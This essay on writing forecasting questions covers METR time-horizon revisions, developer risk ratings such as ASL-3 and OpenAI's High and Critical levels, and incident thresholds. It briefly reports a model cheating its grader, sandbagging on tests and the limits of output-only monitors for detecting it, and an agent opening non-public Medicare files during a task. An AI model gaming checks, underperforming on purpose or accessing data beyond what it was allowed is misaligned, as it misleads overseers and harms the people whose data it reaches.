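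METR changed its method twice in five weeks in early 2026. On January 29 it moved to a suite called Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from the first suite, partly because some were no longer publicly available and others were too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. Most new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but a threshold question depends on the central estimate. An FAQ answer on METR's page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, while Lee's figure, from April 2026, is 3 hours. A question with a threshold of two and a half hours could have resolved yes or no, depending on which figure was used.

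On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops the fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered its estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours, published on February 20, to about 12. So a question asking whether METR would report more than 14 hours by the end of March had a clear Yes answer for eleven days, until METR published a figure that contradicted it.

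Outsiders can also change the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. His estimates also predict success better on data held back from the fitting. Forecasters therefore have reason to distrust a trend drawn through the short tasks, and question writers have reason to state whose estimates count.

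### A question about 24 hours

*Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours by the end of 2026?* In January this looked like a good question. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The longest horizon measured so far was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, dated March 5, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already measured about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, since METR has few very long tasks and has often guessed how long they take humans.

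The single sentence leaves out almost everything that later mattered. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview isn't enough to resolve the question Yes, but it isn't evidence for No either, because the true figure could be 17 hours or 100.

METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to handle. It gives estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Each choice has some justification. Someone worried about what a system can accomplish shouldn't credit it with work it didn't do, but a system that gets around a marking program has also shown some ability, and of a worrying kind. METR's main page did not list the model in a copy from August, and the page's log of updates ended on May 8. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once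 it can stand behind it.

METR changed its time horizon benchmark again on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which would put the record at Cotra's 80th percentile with six weeks of the year left.

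The answer therefore depends on the wording:

| What counts | After June | After November 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Any figure in any METR publication | Yes | Yes |
| Any METR suite, with cheating runs as failures | Not yet | Probably Yes |
| Time Horizon 1.1 only, excluding figures METR calls unreliable | Not yet | Not yet, and Yes is impossible |

The entries in the last column rely on press accounts of an uncertain figure. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If METR's estimates were two-thirds too long, tasks rated at 40 hours would take people 24, and the models would be right at the threshold.

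The third wording is the worst in practice, though it looks the most careful. It excludes everything above 16 hours but asks about 24 hours, so a forecaster who noticed this would correctly answer 0% whatever the models could do.

A better version would count METR's central estimate on whatever suite METR currently uses for time horizons, and treat a lower bound as a Yes only if it is above 24 hours. If METR gives several estimates without choosing one, the estimate that treats cheating as failure would count. The figure would count as first published, even if METR later corrected it. If METR published nothing new, the answer would be No, so the question is partly about whether METR publishes. The writer should say so in the background text, especially as METR warns that its page is not a complete record of the most capable models. In August, the page still had no horizons for Claude Opus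 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### Estimating how long a test will last

A question writer can often predict when a benchmark will saturate. The simplest estimate divides the points left by the recent rate of gain. On Cybench with ten attempts, Anthropic's models went from 35.9% in February 2025 to 76.5% in October, a gain of about 5 points a month. If the test stops being useful at 95%, the remaining 18.5 points would take less than four months, until about early February 2026.

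This is usually too pessimistic, because gains slow down as only the hardest tasks remain. Extrapolating the odds of solving a task allows for that slowdown. At 35.9%, a model solves 0.56 tasks for each one it fails, and at 76.5% it solves 3.26, so the odds grew by a factor of 5.8 in eight months. At 95% the odds are 19, which is another factor of 5.8. On this estimate, the test would have stayed useful for eight more months, until June 2026. On either calculation, it would have stopped being useful before a question written in October 2025 closed at the end of 2026.

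For a time horizon, the remaining life is

remaining life = d × log₂(C / h),

where h is the current record, C is the longest horizon that the suite can measure and d is the doubling time. With a record of 5 hours and a limit of 16, the suite had 1.68 doublings left after November 2025, when Opus 4.5 set the record. At seven months per doubling, that takes it to November 2026. At four months it takes it to the middle of June, and at three months to late April. METR posted its warning about 16 hours on May 8, so the faster rates gave good answers and the long-run rate missed by half a year. In January, though, nobody had published the 16-hour limit, and a question writer would have had to guess it from the number of long tasks.

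Both calculations need a trend, and some tests don't have one. AISI, the UK institute, spent five months building its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI tested the models without the guardrails that public versions have. When a test consists of one long exercise, one model can fail every time and the next can succeed every time, so a score of zero is weak evidence of how long the test will last. Tests with many tasks of graded difficulty at least give some warning.

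### What each remedy costs

Freezing a benchmark version, as in "the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1", gives forecasters a fixed target and stops later edits from changing the answer. But a frozen test keeps its errors and its ceiling, and somebody has to keep running it. Once the makers move to a new version, they have little reason to test new models on the old one, so a question can close without an eligible score even if nobody withdrew the old version. Freezing therefore suits questions that close within a few months.

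Setting a threshold well below the benchmark's ceiling is an easy way to protect against saturation, but the current record may already be close to the ceiling. In January 2026, a threshold of 8 hours would have been well within METR's range, and Opus 4.6 passed it in February. A question using that threshold would have resolved correctly, but forecasters would have learned nothing from it about the rest of the year. One fix is to ask when a model will first pass 8 hours.

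An index that combines many tests is less affected by a flaw in any one of them. In a plain average of 40 tests, an error of 10 points on one moves the result by a quarter of a point. People already use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, as a proxy for the time horizon. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a new model 15 points ahead of the last one that METR measured well would have a horizon three doublings longer, or 8 times as long. With four points per doubling the factor would be 13, and with six it would be 5.7, and no data support the rule beyond METR's range. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index in a similar way and estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

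Naam mainly objects that such figures describe work that a computer can grade. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His adjustment is debatable, and work inside an AI company differs from METR's tasks in many ways. It would still be unwise to present a question about an index to forecasters as a question about what AI can do unsupervised at work. Another drawback of using an index for dangerous capabilities is that a general score can rise without any change in hacking or biology ability.

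A named resolver with discretion can handle problems nobody foresaw, such as three readings for one model, but forecasters then have to guess the resolver's views. Resolvers can reduce the guessing by publishing a ruling as soon as a problem appears. In June, for example, the resolver of the 24-hour question could have announced which of the GPT-5.6 Sol readings would count. Such rulings favor forecasters who check for them, so the platform should notify everyone who has made a forecast.

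Annulment can bias forecasts here too, because tests tend to break when models do well. Suppose the chance of a horizon above 24 hours is 30%, and in half of those cases the suite saturates and the resolver annuls the question. The question then has an 85% chance of surviving and a 15% chance of resolving Yes, so the chance of Yes if it survives is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%. A forecaster who wants a good score should answer 18%, even though they believe the chance of a long horizon is 30%. A policy-maker who reads the 18% as that chance will underestimate the risk. A second question on whether the resolver will annul the first would show the difference.

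### The successor clause in Manifold's market

A successor clause lets a question resolve on a new version of its benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* copies its successor clause from AI Digest's survey for 2026. If METR releases an updated suite that is clearly the old one's successor and of "comparable difficulty" at any given task length, the question resolves on the updated suite. The doubling time comes from a line fitted to the logarithm of the horizons of record-setting models over the 12 months up to the latest record. Eli Lifland, who also resolved the 2025 survey, has the final say.

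The clause became relevant almost immediately. A commenter on the market gave January 25 as the survey's last day, and METR released Time Horizon 1.1 on January 29. This is an easy case because METR built the new suite on the old one and ran 14 models on both, which lets anyone compare the results.

What the clause lacks is a rule for joining the old series to the new. A trader pointed out that the new suite raised the figures for late 2025, which makes growth during 2026 look slower. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the first suite and 5 hours and 20 minutes in METR's January table. Suppose a model reaches 24 hours exactly a year later. From the old figure that is 2.32 doublings, or one every 5.2 months, and from the new figure it is 2.17, or one every 5.5. Manifold's ranges divide at 5.5 months, and the new figure gives 5.53, so the two starting points pay out to different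 traders. (This uses two points instead of the market's fitted line, which would soften the effect.)

The November suite is a harder case. METR presents it as an update of the same chart, which is a reason to call it a clear successor. But comparable difficulty at the same length is hard to establish when most of the human times are estimates and some of the tasks need judgment. Models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations for its own use, its staff found none of the results useful. A task of this kind with an estimated length of 20 hours may be much harder for a model than a 20-hour programming task. If Lifland rejects the suite on those grounds, the question will have to be resolved with a suite that can't measure the leading models.

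There is also no rule for a result that isn't a single number. The fitted line needs a value for Mythos Preview, whose result is only "at least 16 hours". Whether GPT-5.6 Sol is in the calculation depends on how cheating is treated. At 11.3 hours it isn't a record and is left out. At 71 hours it is a record, and the rise from five hours in November 2025 to 71 by June is 3.8 doublings in about seven months, or one every 1.8 months. That rate falls in the market's fastest range, under three months, to which traders gave 18% in one copy of the page.

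The market does work well if METR stops publishing. One trader calculated that if METR had stopped after Opus 4.6, the formula would still have given an answer of 3.7 months, based on the seven records in the year before that model's release. That answer would have been out of date, but forecasters could have predicted it.

A tighter clause would replace "comparable difficulty" with a check that anyone can perform. For instance, the new suite counts if METR has run at least five models on both suites, all with horizons between 1 and 16 hours on the old one, and the new figures are on average within 25% of the old. The range matters because Fithian found that the same multiple of human time can mean very different gains in difficulty, so agreement on five-minute tasks would be weak evidence of agreement on day-long ones. The calculation would then use figures from only one suite and leave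 out any model that lacks one. If the new suite fails the check, the last estimate from the old one stands.

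## Writing a question on what developers report

When a test like Cybench saturates, a developer can switch to harder exercises and keep grading its models on the same scale, so a question about the rating doesn't need a new benchmark. The question does depend on the developer keeping the scale, and OpenAI dropped one of its scales in 2025.

The best argument for a question on what developers report is that nobody knows a model as well as its developer. The company can test the model before release, with the safeguards off, as often as it can afford. It can also weigh many kinds of evidence together, which no leaderboard does. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, OpenAI and Anthropic assess biological risk by combining written tests, simulated uplift trials and red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

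A rating also helps predict what a company will do next. Binksmith and colleagues explain that under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model that scored High or Critical before safeguards needed measures to reduce the risk once it was released. There are also more ratings to ask about now. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by independent experts, counts at least 12 companies with safety frameworks, and the number more than doubled during 2025.

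All this concerns what developers know, though, and a question settles on what they publish.

### From capability to published rating

The question writer has to say whether products and unreleased models count. OpenAI rates products as well as bare models. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a system that joins a model to a web browser, a terminal and the user's connected accounts. The same model with fewer tools might earn a lower rating. Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* excluded any model that had not reached at least a substantial group of outside testers, so a system that a company kept for its own staff could not have settled it, however dangerous. (ASL-3 is Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3. In Anthropic's first policy, it covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or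 that show low-level autonomy.)

Developers also publish on their own schedule. According to FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, Anthropic's policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. The latest dates from August 2026, so the next is due around February 2027. A question that closes on December 31, 2026 would miss anything first disclosed in that report. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?* avoids this by using the date the model finished training, no matter when the developer discloses that it qualifies. That date is closer to what most people want to know, but the market has to stay open long after the period it covers.

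Developers also leave out details about their tests. *AI and Biological Risk* criticizes Anthropic for not explicitly stating how skilled the participants were in its uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, and criticizes the red-teaming results for GPT-5 for coming with too little context to interpret. A resolver can still look up the developer's rating, but nobody outside the company can check whether it was right.

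Finally, the developer interprets its own threshold. In the Opus 4 trial, Anthropic set the worrying level at five times the control group's score. The control group scored 25%, so the worrying level was 125%. Either the scale runs past 100% or no model could have reached that level. *AI and Biological Risk*, which takes this point from Epoch AI, assumes the scale runs past 100%.

The wording of a threshold can also be much broader than its name, so forecasters answering the same question may picture very different capabilities. Binksmith and colleagues told survey respondents that OpenAI's autonomy category was about misuse that adapts to its environment and evades attempts to shut it down. But Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* quotes OpenAI's definition of Medium, which a model could meet either by reliably completing varied chains of actions and acquiring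 resources, for instance by renting a server, or by doing well-specified coding tasks on a toy repository.

### The survey's four questions on OpenAI's ratings

The AI 2025 survey, which did well on benchmarks, asked whether four of OpenAI's ratings would rise above their levels for the company's o1-preview model by the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the results:

| Risk area | Level asked about | Median forecast | Outcome |
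|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium or higher | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | High or higher | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Medium or higher | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | High or higher | 40% | Not settled |

Two of these settled quickly. By the time Binksmith and colleagues posted an update on May 8, 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research had reached Medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini had reached Medium on autonomy. In April, OpenAI had replaced its framework with one that has only High and Critical levels and tracks AI self-improvement instead of autonomy. If the two models had come out a few months later, the resolver would have had no Medium rating to use.

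The new framework also ended the persuasion question. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion risks by other means, such as restricting the use of its tools in political campaigning. Ten members of a Harvard student group had put the chance at 41% on Metaculus in February 2025, almost exactly the survey's median, but neither forecast will be scored.

Resolving the question as No, on a literal reading, would also have been defensible. The question was whether OpenAI would have reported a High score on persuasion by December 31, 2025, and it hadn't. With that resolution, a 40% forecast would have scored 0.16. The survey team's decision to annul is fair to people who were forecasting the models rather than OpenAI's policy, but the criteria didn't say which one the question was about.

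The CBRN question had the same problem but ended differently. In May, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that it too would close as ambiguous, because the new framework tracks "Biological and Chemical" capability instead. By the end of the year, the team had resolved it as Yes. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met" the old definition's bar for helping people with basic training. Resolving it this way requires treating the new category as equivalent to the old one and accepting the way OpenAI worded its ratings that year, and the question's wording provides for neither. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it treated the model as High on biology as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

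Nine forecasters gave a 40% chance on Metaculus' copy of the question in mid-2025. In July 2026, more than six months after the question closed, Metaculus still showed it as unresolved, with the forecast at 10%. The models had not become less capable, so the lower forecast probably reflects doubt about whether a precaution on a renamed scale counts.

The team's ruling on the CBRN question greatly affects how accurate the forecasts look. The median forecasts on the three settled questions have Brier scores of 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for CBRN. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. It would be 0.14 if the team had annulled the CBRN question as planned, and 0.12 if it had ruled No.

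### Did forecasters expect OpenAI to under-report?

Epoch AI suggests that respondents got CBRN wrong partly because they overrated OpenAI's incentive to under-report a rise in risk, just as they had overrated the incentive to under-report high Cybench scores. Epoch AI thinks this was a minor factor, since the same incentive exists in every risk area and respondents were on the right side for cybersecurity and autonomy. It attributes most of the error to their doubts about uplift for non-experts.

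The argument from the other areas is weaker than it looks. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions asked about the Medium level, which did not require safeguards, while the other two asked about High, which did. People who expected under-reporting should have lowered their forecasts most for High, and the High forecasts were indeed lower, at 30% and 40% against 60% and 65% for Medium. But High is also harder to reach, which would produce the same pattern, and four medians are too few to show which explanation is right.

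The outcomes are a better test, though a small one. No question resolved No, as one would have if OpenAI had suppressed a rating for the whole year. On biology, the company's precaution went in the opposite direction from what respondents feared. Persuasion is the only area where outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI suppressed a rating, because the company stopped publishing that rating while it stood at Medium.

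Forecasters can allow for both kinds of error. Let c be the chance that some model really meets the threshold, r the chance that the developer says so if it does, and q the chance that the developer declares the level out of caution if it doesn't. Then

chance of Yes = c·r + (1 − c)·q.

Someone who thinks c is 50%, r is 60% and the developer never errs on the side of caution will forecast 30%. So will someone who thinks c is 10%, the developer always admits it and q is about 22%. The survey's 30% is therefore not an estimate of how likely the models were to become dangerous. A writer who wants c should also ask respondents for r and q.

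### "Treated as", "cannot rule out" and "has reached"

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action". It said it had clearly ruled out ASL-3 risks for every previous model but could not do so for Opus 4. It also said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had "definitively passed" the threshold for those safeguards.

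Of these statements, only "has reached" is a finding about the model. Treating a model as High is a decision about safeguards. Saying that High cannot be ruled out is mostly a remark about the tests, because weak tests can leave the question open for a harmless model as easily as for a dangerous one.

OpenAI has made three different kinds of statement about its models' cybersecurity capabilities within one year. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and on September 1 it named Astra its first model at that level. A question on whether OpenAI would report a Critical model by August 31 should therefore have resolved No, but a resolver who accepted "cannot rule out" would have resolved it Yes. The lone forecaster on Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI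 system has achieved* (2025) had expected High in April 2026 and Critical in April 2027. Critical came more than seven months early. Whether High came early or late depends on whether the February precaution counts as a report that a system "has achieved" it.

Manifold's traders found out in 2025 how much this matters, because three markets faced Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 with three different sets of rules:

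- The market on whether a model would be "dangerously ASL-3" relied on the best judgment of its author, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. It resolved Yes on May 23. One trader objected that the question was about capabilities and not about safeguards. A reply in the comments was that having to deploy the precautions is what makes a model ASL-3.
- Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* required a public message that asserted it "clearly, credibly, and without hedging". Its author was about to resolve Yes when a commenter quoted Anthropic's caveat, and then decided to wait. One copy of the page shows a price of 89%, while *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5's release, recorded 37%.
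- A market on Manifold about Anthropic's first ASL-3 system needed a "clear public disclosure" that the company had found a model to qualify. The author ruled "not yet" in May. In November the same author decided to count Claude Opus 4.5, because its system card said that Anthropic had "determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate".

That last sentence is still about safeguards, so the November ruling rests on wording not much firmer than what the author had rejected in May. The author admitted finding the system cards "fairly confusing" on this point. Developers may also have reasons to be careful with these words. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether the company had technically kept an earlier promise because it had not determined that Opus 4 was ASL-3.

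FutureSearch estimates a 78% chance that, by May 21, 2027, there will be either a formal statement that a model has crossed one of Anthropic's next thresholds or an activation of equivalent safeguards. It considers safeguards the most probable route. The question is reasonable, but the 78% is mainly a forecast of Anthropic's security measures, so quoting it as the chance of a more dangerous model would be wrong.

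Anthropic has since made a kind of statement that the wording of these markets does not cover. According to FutureSearch, the company said in an amended filing for its share offering, dated November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. It based this on expected progress and overall acceleration, not on the observed abilities of its current models, and it named no model. FutureSearch concludes that the filing does not settle its question. The same doubt applies to Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), where two forecasters expected a report of AI R&D level 4 in August 2027. A resolver who relied on headlines could close that question nine months before the forecasters' date, even though its wording requires "an AI system".

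### Criteria that keep them apart

A question with several possible answers handles this better than a yes-or-no question. Here is the earlier question about the invented Developer D again, with the definition of High copied into the background text.

*What is the strongest statement that Developer D will publish by December 31, 2027 about one of its models and the High level for biological risk?*

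- *Reached.* D states that a named model meets the definition of High, or rates it High, and does not call the rating provisional or precautionary.
- *Treated as High.* D says that it is treating a named model as High, or switches on safeguards that its framework reserves for High, without stating that the model meets the definition.
- *Not ruled out.* D says that it cannot exclude that a named model meets the definition, and does neither of the things above.
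- *Category dropped.* D stops rating biological risk before making any of these statements.
- *None of these.* D says that its models fall short, or publishes nothing on the subject.

The rules would then cover the gaps described earlier:

- *Sources.* D's system cards, risk reports, official posts and regulatory filings count. Interviews, leaks and press reports do not.
- *Models.* Any model that D has trained counts, released or not, alone or with tools. Statements about the company as a whole or about future models do not count.
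- *Dates.* The date of publication decides, and a later retraction changes nothing.
- *Renamed levels.* The resolver picks the new level whose definition is closest to the copied one and announces the choice within 30 days of the change.

Under these rules, Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 would be "Treated as High", and OpenAI's September statement about Astra would be "Reached" if it were about cybersecurity. Anthropic's filing of November 10 would fall under "None of these", which some readers may find absurd for such a striking admission. A writer who cares more about the company's overall position than about any one model should add an answer that covers it. On a platform that allows only Yes or No, the best substitute is two questions, one on "Reached" and one on "Reached or treated as High". The difference between the two forecasts shows how much of the probability comes from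 caution.

### Leaning less on the developer's word

Requiring an outside evaluator to confirm the developer's statement can make a question resolve No even when a model has reached the threshold, because evaluators publish on only some models. Suppose a model has reached the threshold, the developer will say so with 80% probability, and an evaluator will independently publish the same finding with 30% probability. A question that requires both has a 24% chance of resolving Yes, while one that accepts either has an 86% chance. The stricter question's outcome depends mostly on whether an evaluator publishes. Requiring both makes sense when a false Yes would do more harm than a false No.

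A looser version accepts reports from any competent outsider. Manifold's question on when a system would first qualify as ASL-3 accepts a disclosure by "any credible research institution", with a one-week poll if traders disagree about who is credible. The institution must explicitly mention Anthropic's framework, so the author does not have to judge the evidence. But a laboratory's alarming findings would not count if it described them only in its own terms.

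Naming several developers protects a question against one company's silence or change of policy. If five companies each have an independent 20% chance of declaring the level, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and the chance that at least two do is 26%. An "at least one" question depends heavily on the company with the lowest bar, so "at least two" is often more informative. The levels also have to be comparable. *AI and Biological Risk* matches OpenAI's High on biology with Anthropic's CBRN-3, since both concern substantial help to novices, but some scales have no counterpart at other companies. Metaculus avoids the comparison by running a separate question for each developer and scale, but most of these questions attract few forecasters. One copy of Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system has reached* (2025), on Google's levels for instrumental reasoning, has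 one forecaster. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), on CBRN level 4, has three. Only the question on OpenAI's self-improvement levels attracted many, with 42.

A question needs a rule for what happens if the developer reports nothing. The market on Anthropic's first ASL-3 system is to close without an answer, after a six-month delay, if the company announces a policy that would prevent the disclosure. That rule doesn't cover a company that simply stops mentioning the subject, which is more likely. Counting silence as No is simpler and lets forecasters account for the risk of silence, as long as the question's title uses "report" rather than "reach".

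Laws now make it less likely that a developer will publish nothing, but they don't prescribe the wording. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers still set their own thresholds, so a resolver can expect a document, but not necessarily one that uses the word "High". A question also has to name the document, because Anthropic already has more than one scale. FutureSearch places Anthropic's cyber tiers in a "Frontier Compliance Framework" and its AI research threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The accord that six US technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary.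 Securities law may matter more than any of these, since a share filing prompted Anthropic's statement on automated research. FutureSearch notes that exposure to securities law could also make a listed company more cautious about formal declarations.

### A question with named confirmers

*Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic* shows how these choices work together. It concerns sandbagging, in which an AI system deliberately does worse on a test than it could, for instance to look safe enough for release. The question covers February 13, 2026 to December 31, 2027. It resolves Yes if Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta AI or xAI confirms a case in a leading model, or if one of four outside bodies does: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute.

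The criteria rightly require the source to state that the model performed below its ability and that this was intentional or strategic, so a vague remark about "scheming" isn't enough. They also rightly exclude models that testers had told to underperform, and set the answer to No if nobody confirms a case by the deadline.

A report from one of the outside bodies can also resolve the question Yes, but it isn't required, because a company's own blog post is enough. The title mentions only "a Western frontier AI lab", so a forecaster who reads no further will miss four of the nine possible sources. One of those four, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, before the question period began. Adding "or its successor" would cover the change.

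The clause on private confirmation is worse. It allows the question to resolve Yes on "credible private confirmation" from one of the named organizations, even without full public details. Forecasters can't see or debate such evidence, and someone who works at one of these organizations could already know the answer. The writer probably wanted to avoid a false No. A resolver who receives private evidence could instead ask the organization to publish a one-sentence confirmation before the deadline, and count the case only if it does.

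The No is also hard to interpret. In December 2025 the UK institute reported that it had analyzed more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests without yet detecting unprompted sandbagging. In a separate exercise, it found that methods that use only a model's outputs were largely ineffective at detecting sandbagging, and that the more promising methods need deep access to the model, which developers control. Outside bodies can therefore confirm a case mainly where a developer has given them that access. A No at the end of 2027 could mean that no model sandbagged, that nobody could tell, or that somebody detected it and did not publish. A companion question would narrow this down: how many of the five companies will, by the same date, have given a named outside body access to the internal workings of a leading model for tests of sandbagging?

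## Writing a question on a real-world event

The best argument for an event-anchored question is that an attack happens whether or not anyone has a scale for it. A benchmark's makers can retire it, and a developer can rename its risk levels or not disclose them. The question is also about the harm itself, so nobody has to argue over whether a score or rating stands for something that matters. A developer can raise a test score by training on similar problems, but that training can't produce a Yes on an attack.

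Event questions also last longer, since a test from 2026 is unlikely to still tell models apart in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments) said 70%.

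The answer to a question on a real-world event also depends on safeguards, defenders and criminals' habits, which a test score doesn't measure. Someone planning a hospital's cyber defenses needs to know their combined effect.

### What a No is worth

Because of that breadth, a No is weak reassurance. Suppose that a model can help with an attack. To use invented numbers, in one year there is a 10% chance that somebody attempts one, then a 30% chance that they get past the safeguards, a 50% chance that they succeed, and a 60% chance that investigators establish the AI's part. Multiplying these gives a 0.9% chance of a Yes. An observer who was 50% sure of the capability in January should still be 49.8% sure after a No in December.

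A Yes is more informative than a No. Experts surveyed for *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* estimated the chance that a worm, a program that spreads itself between computers, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. If the chance were 6% with the capability widespread and 2% without it, an attack of that size would triple the odds that the capability was widespread, while a year without one would lower them by about 4%.

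The rarer the event, the longer the wait. Suppose that the yearly risk of some catastrophe is either 0.3% or 1.5%, two estimates that come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. A year without an event has a probability of 0.997 if the lower figure is right and 0.985 if the higher one is. Each quiet year therefore favors the lower figure by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.012 to 1. The number of quiet years, n, that it takes to reach odds of 20 to 1 comes from

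(0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 247.

Ten years without a catastrophe would move someone who started at even odds to only 53% for the lower figure. A single catastrophe would favor the higher figure by 5 to 1, enough to cancel the evidence from about 133 years without one. Asking separately about fifty countries wouldn't show any sooner which figure is right, because each country carries only about a fiftieth of the risk.

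The Brier score's weakness on rare disasters shows up in these two forecasts as well:

| | Forecast of 0.3% | Forecast of 1.5% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year without an event | 0.000009 | 0.000225 | 0.000216 |
| Year with an event | 0.994009 | 0.970225 | 0.023784 |

If the true annual risk is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that nothing happens in ten years, which would leave the forecaster who said 0.3% ahead. In the earlier calculation, the better forecaster's expected lead reached two standard deviations after about 340 ordinary questions. The same calculation here gives about 1,640 years.

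### Choosing the size of the harm

With a lower threshold, more events qualify and the question resolves sooner. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. For at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, they gave 40%. Assuming a constant risk over the roughly six years that remained, those forecasts are equivalent to about 23% and 8% a year.

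A question that resolves on either deaths or dollar losses will usually be decided by whichever threshold is easier to reach. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* makes the two thresholds equivalent by counting each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths equal $1 billion. At that rate, the 50 deaths in the Forecasting Research Institute's question count as $500 million, a two-hundredth of the $100 billion in losses that would also resolve it. The 62% is therefore probably mostly a forecast about deaths, and quoting it as the chance of a $100 billion disaster would be misleading.

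The criteria also have to define what counts as financial damage. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million of damage in 2026 directly attributable to a system's uncontrolled behavior. Its background text mentions a wrong chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. If lost share value counts as damage, one wrong answer would qualify as a catastrophe on the scale of the institute's question. A careful writer would exclude falls in share prices and name the source for the damage estimate, such as the victim's audited accounts.

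### The Medicare breach and the reporting delay

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release. One task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. While looking for the answer, an agent running the model opened non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the breach to June 18 and OpenAI's notice to the government to September 10, which is 84 days later. Government emails and messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, fill in the rest:

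| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent opens the files |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
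| September 24 | The government announces the breach |

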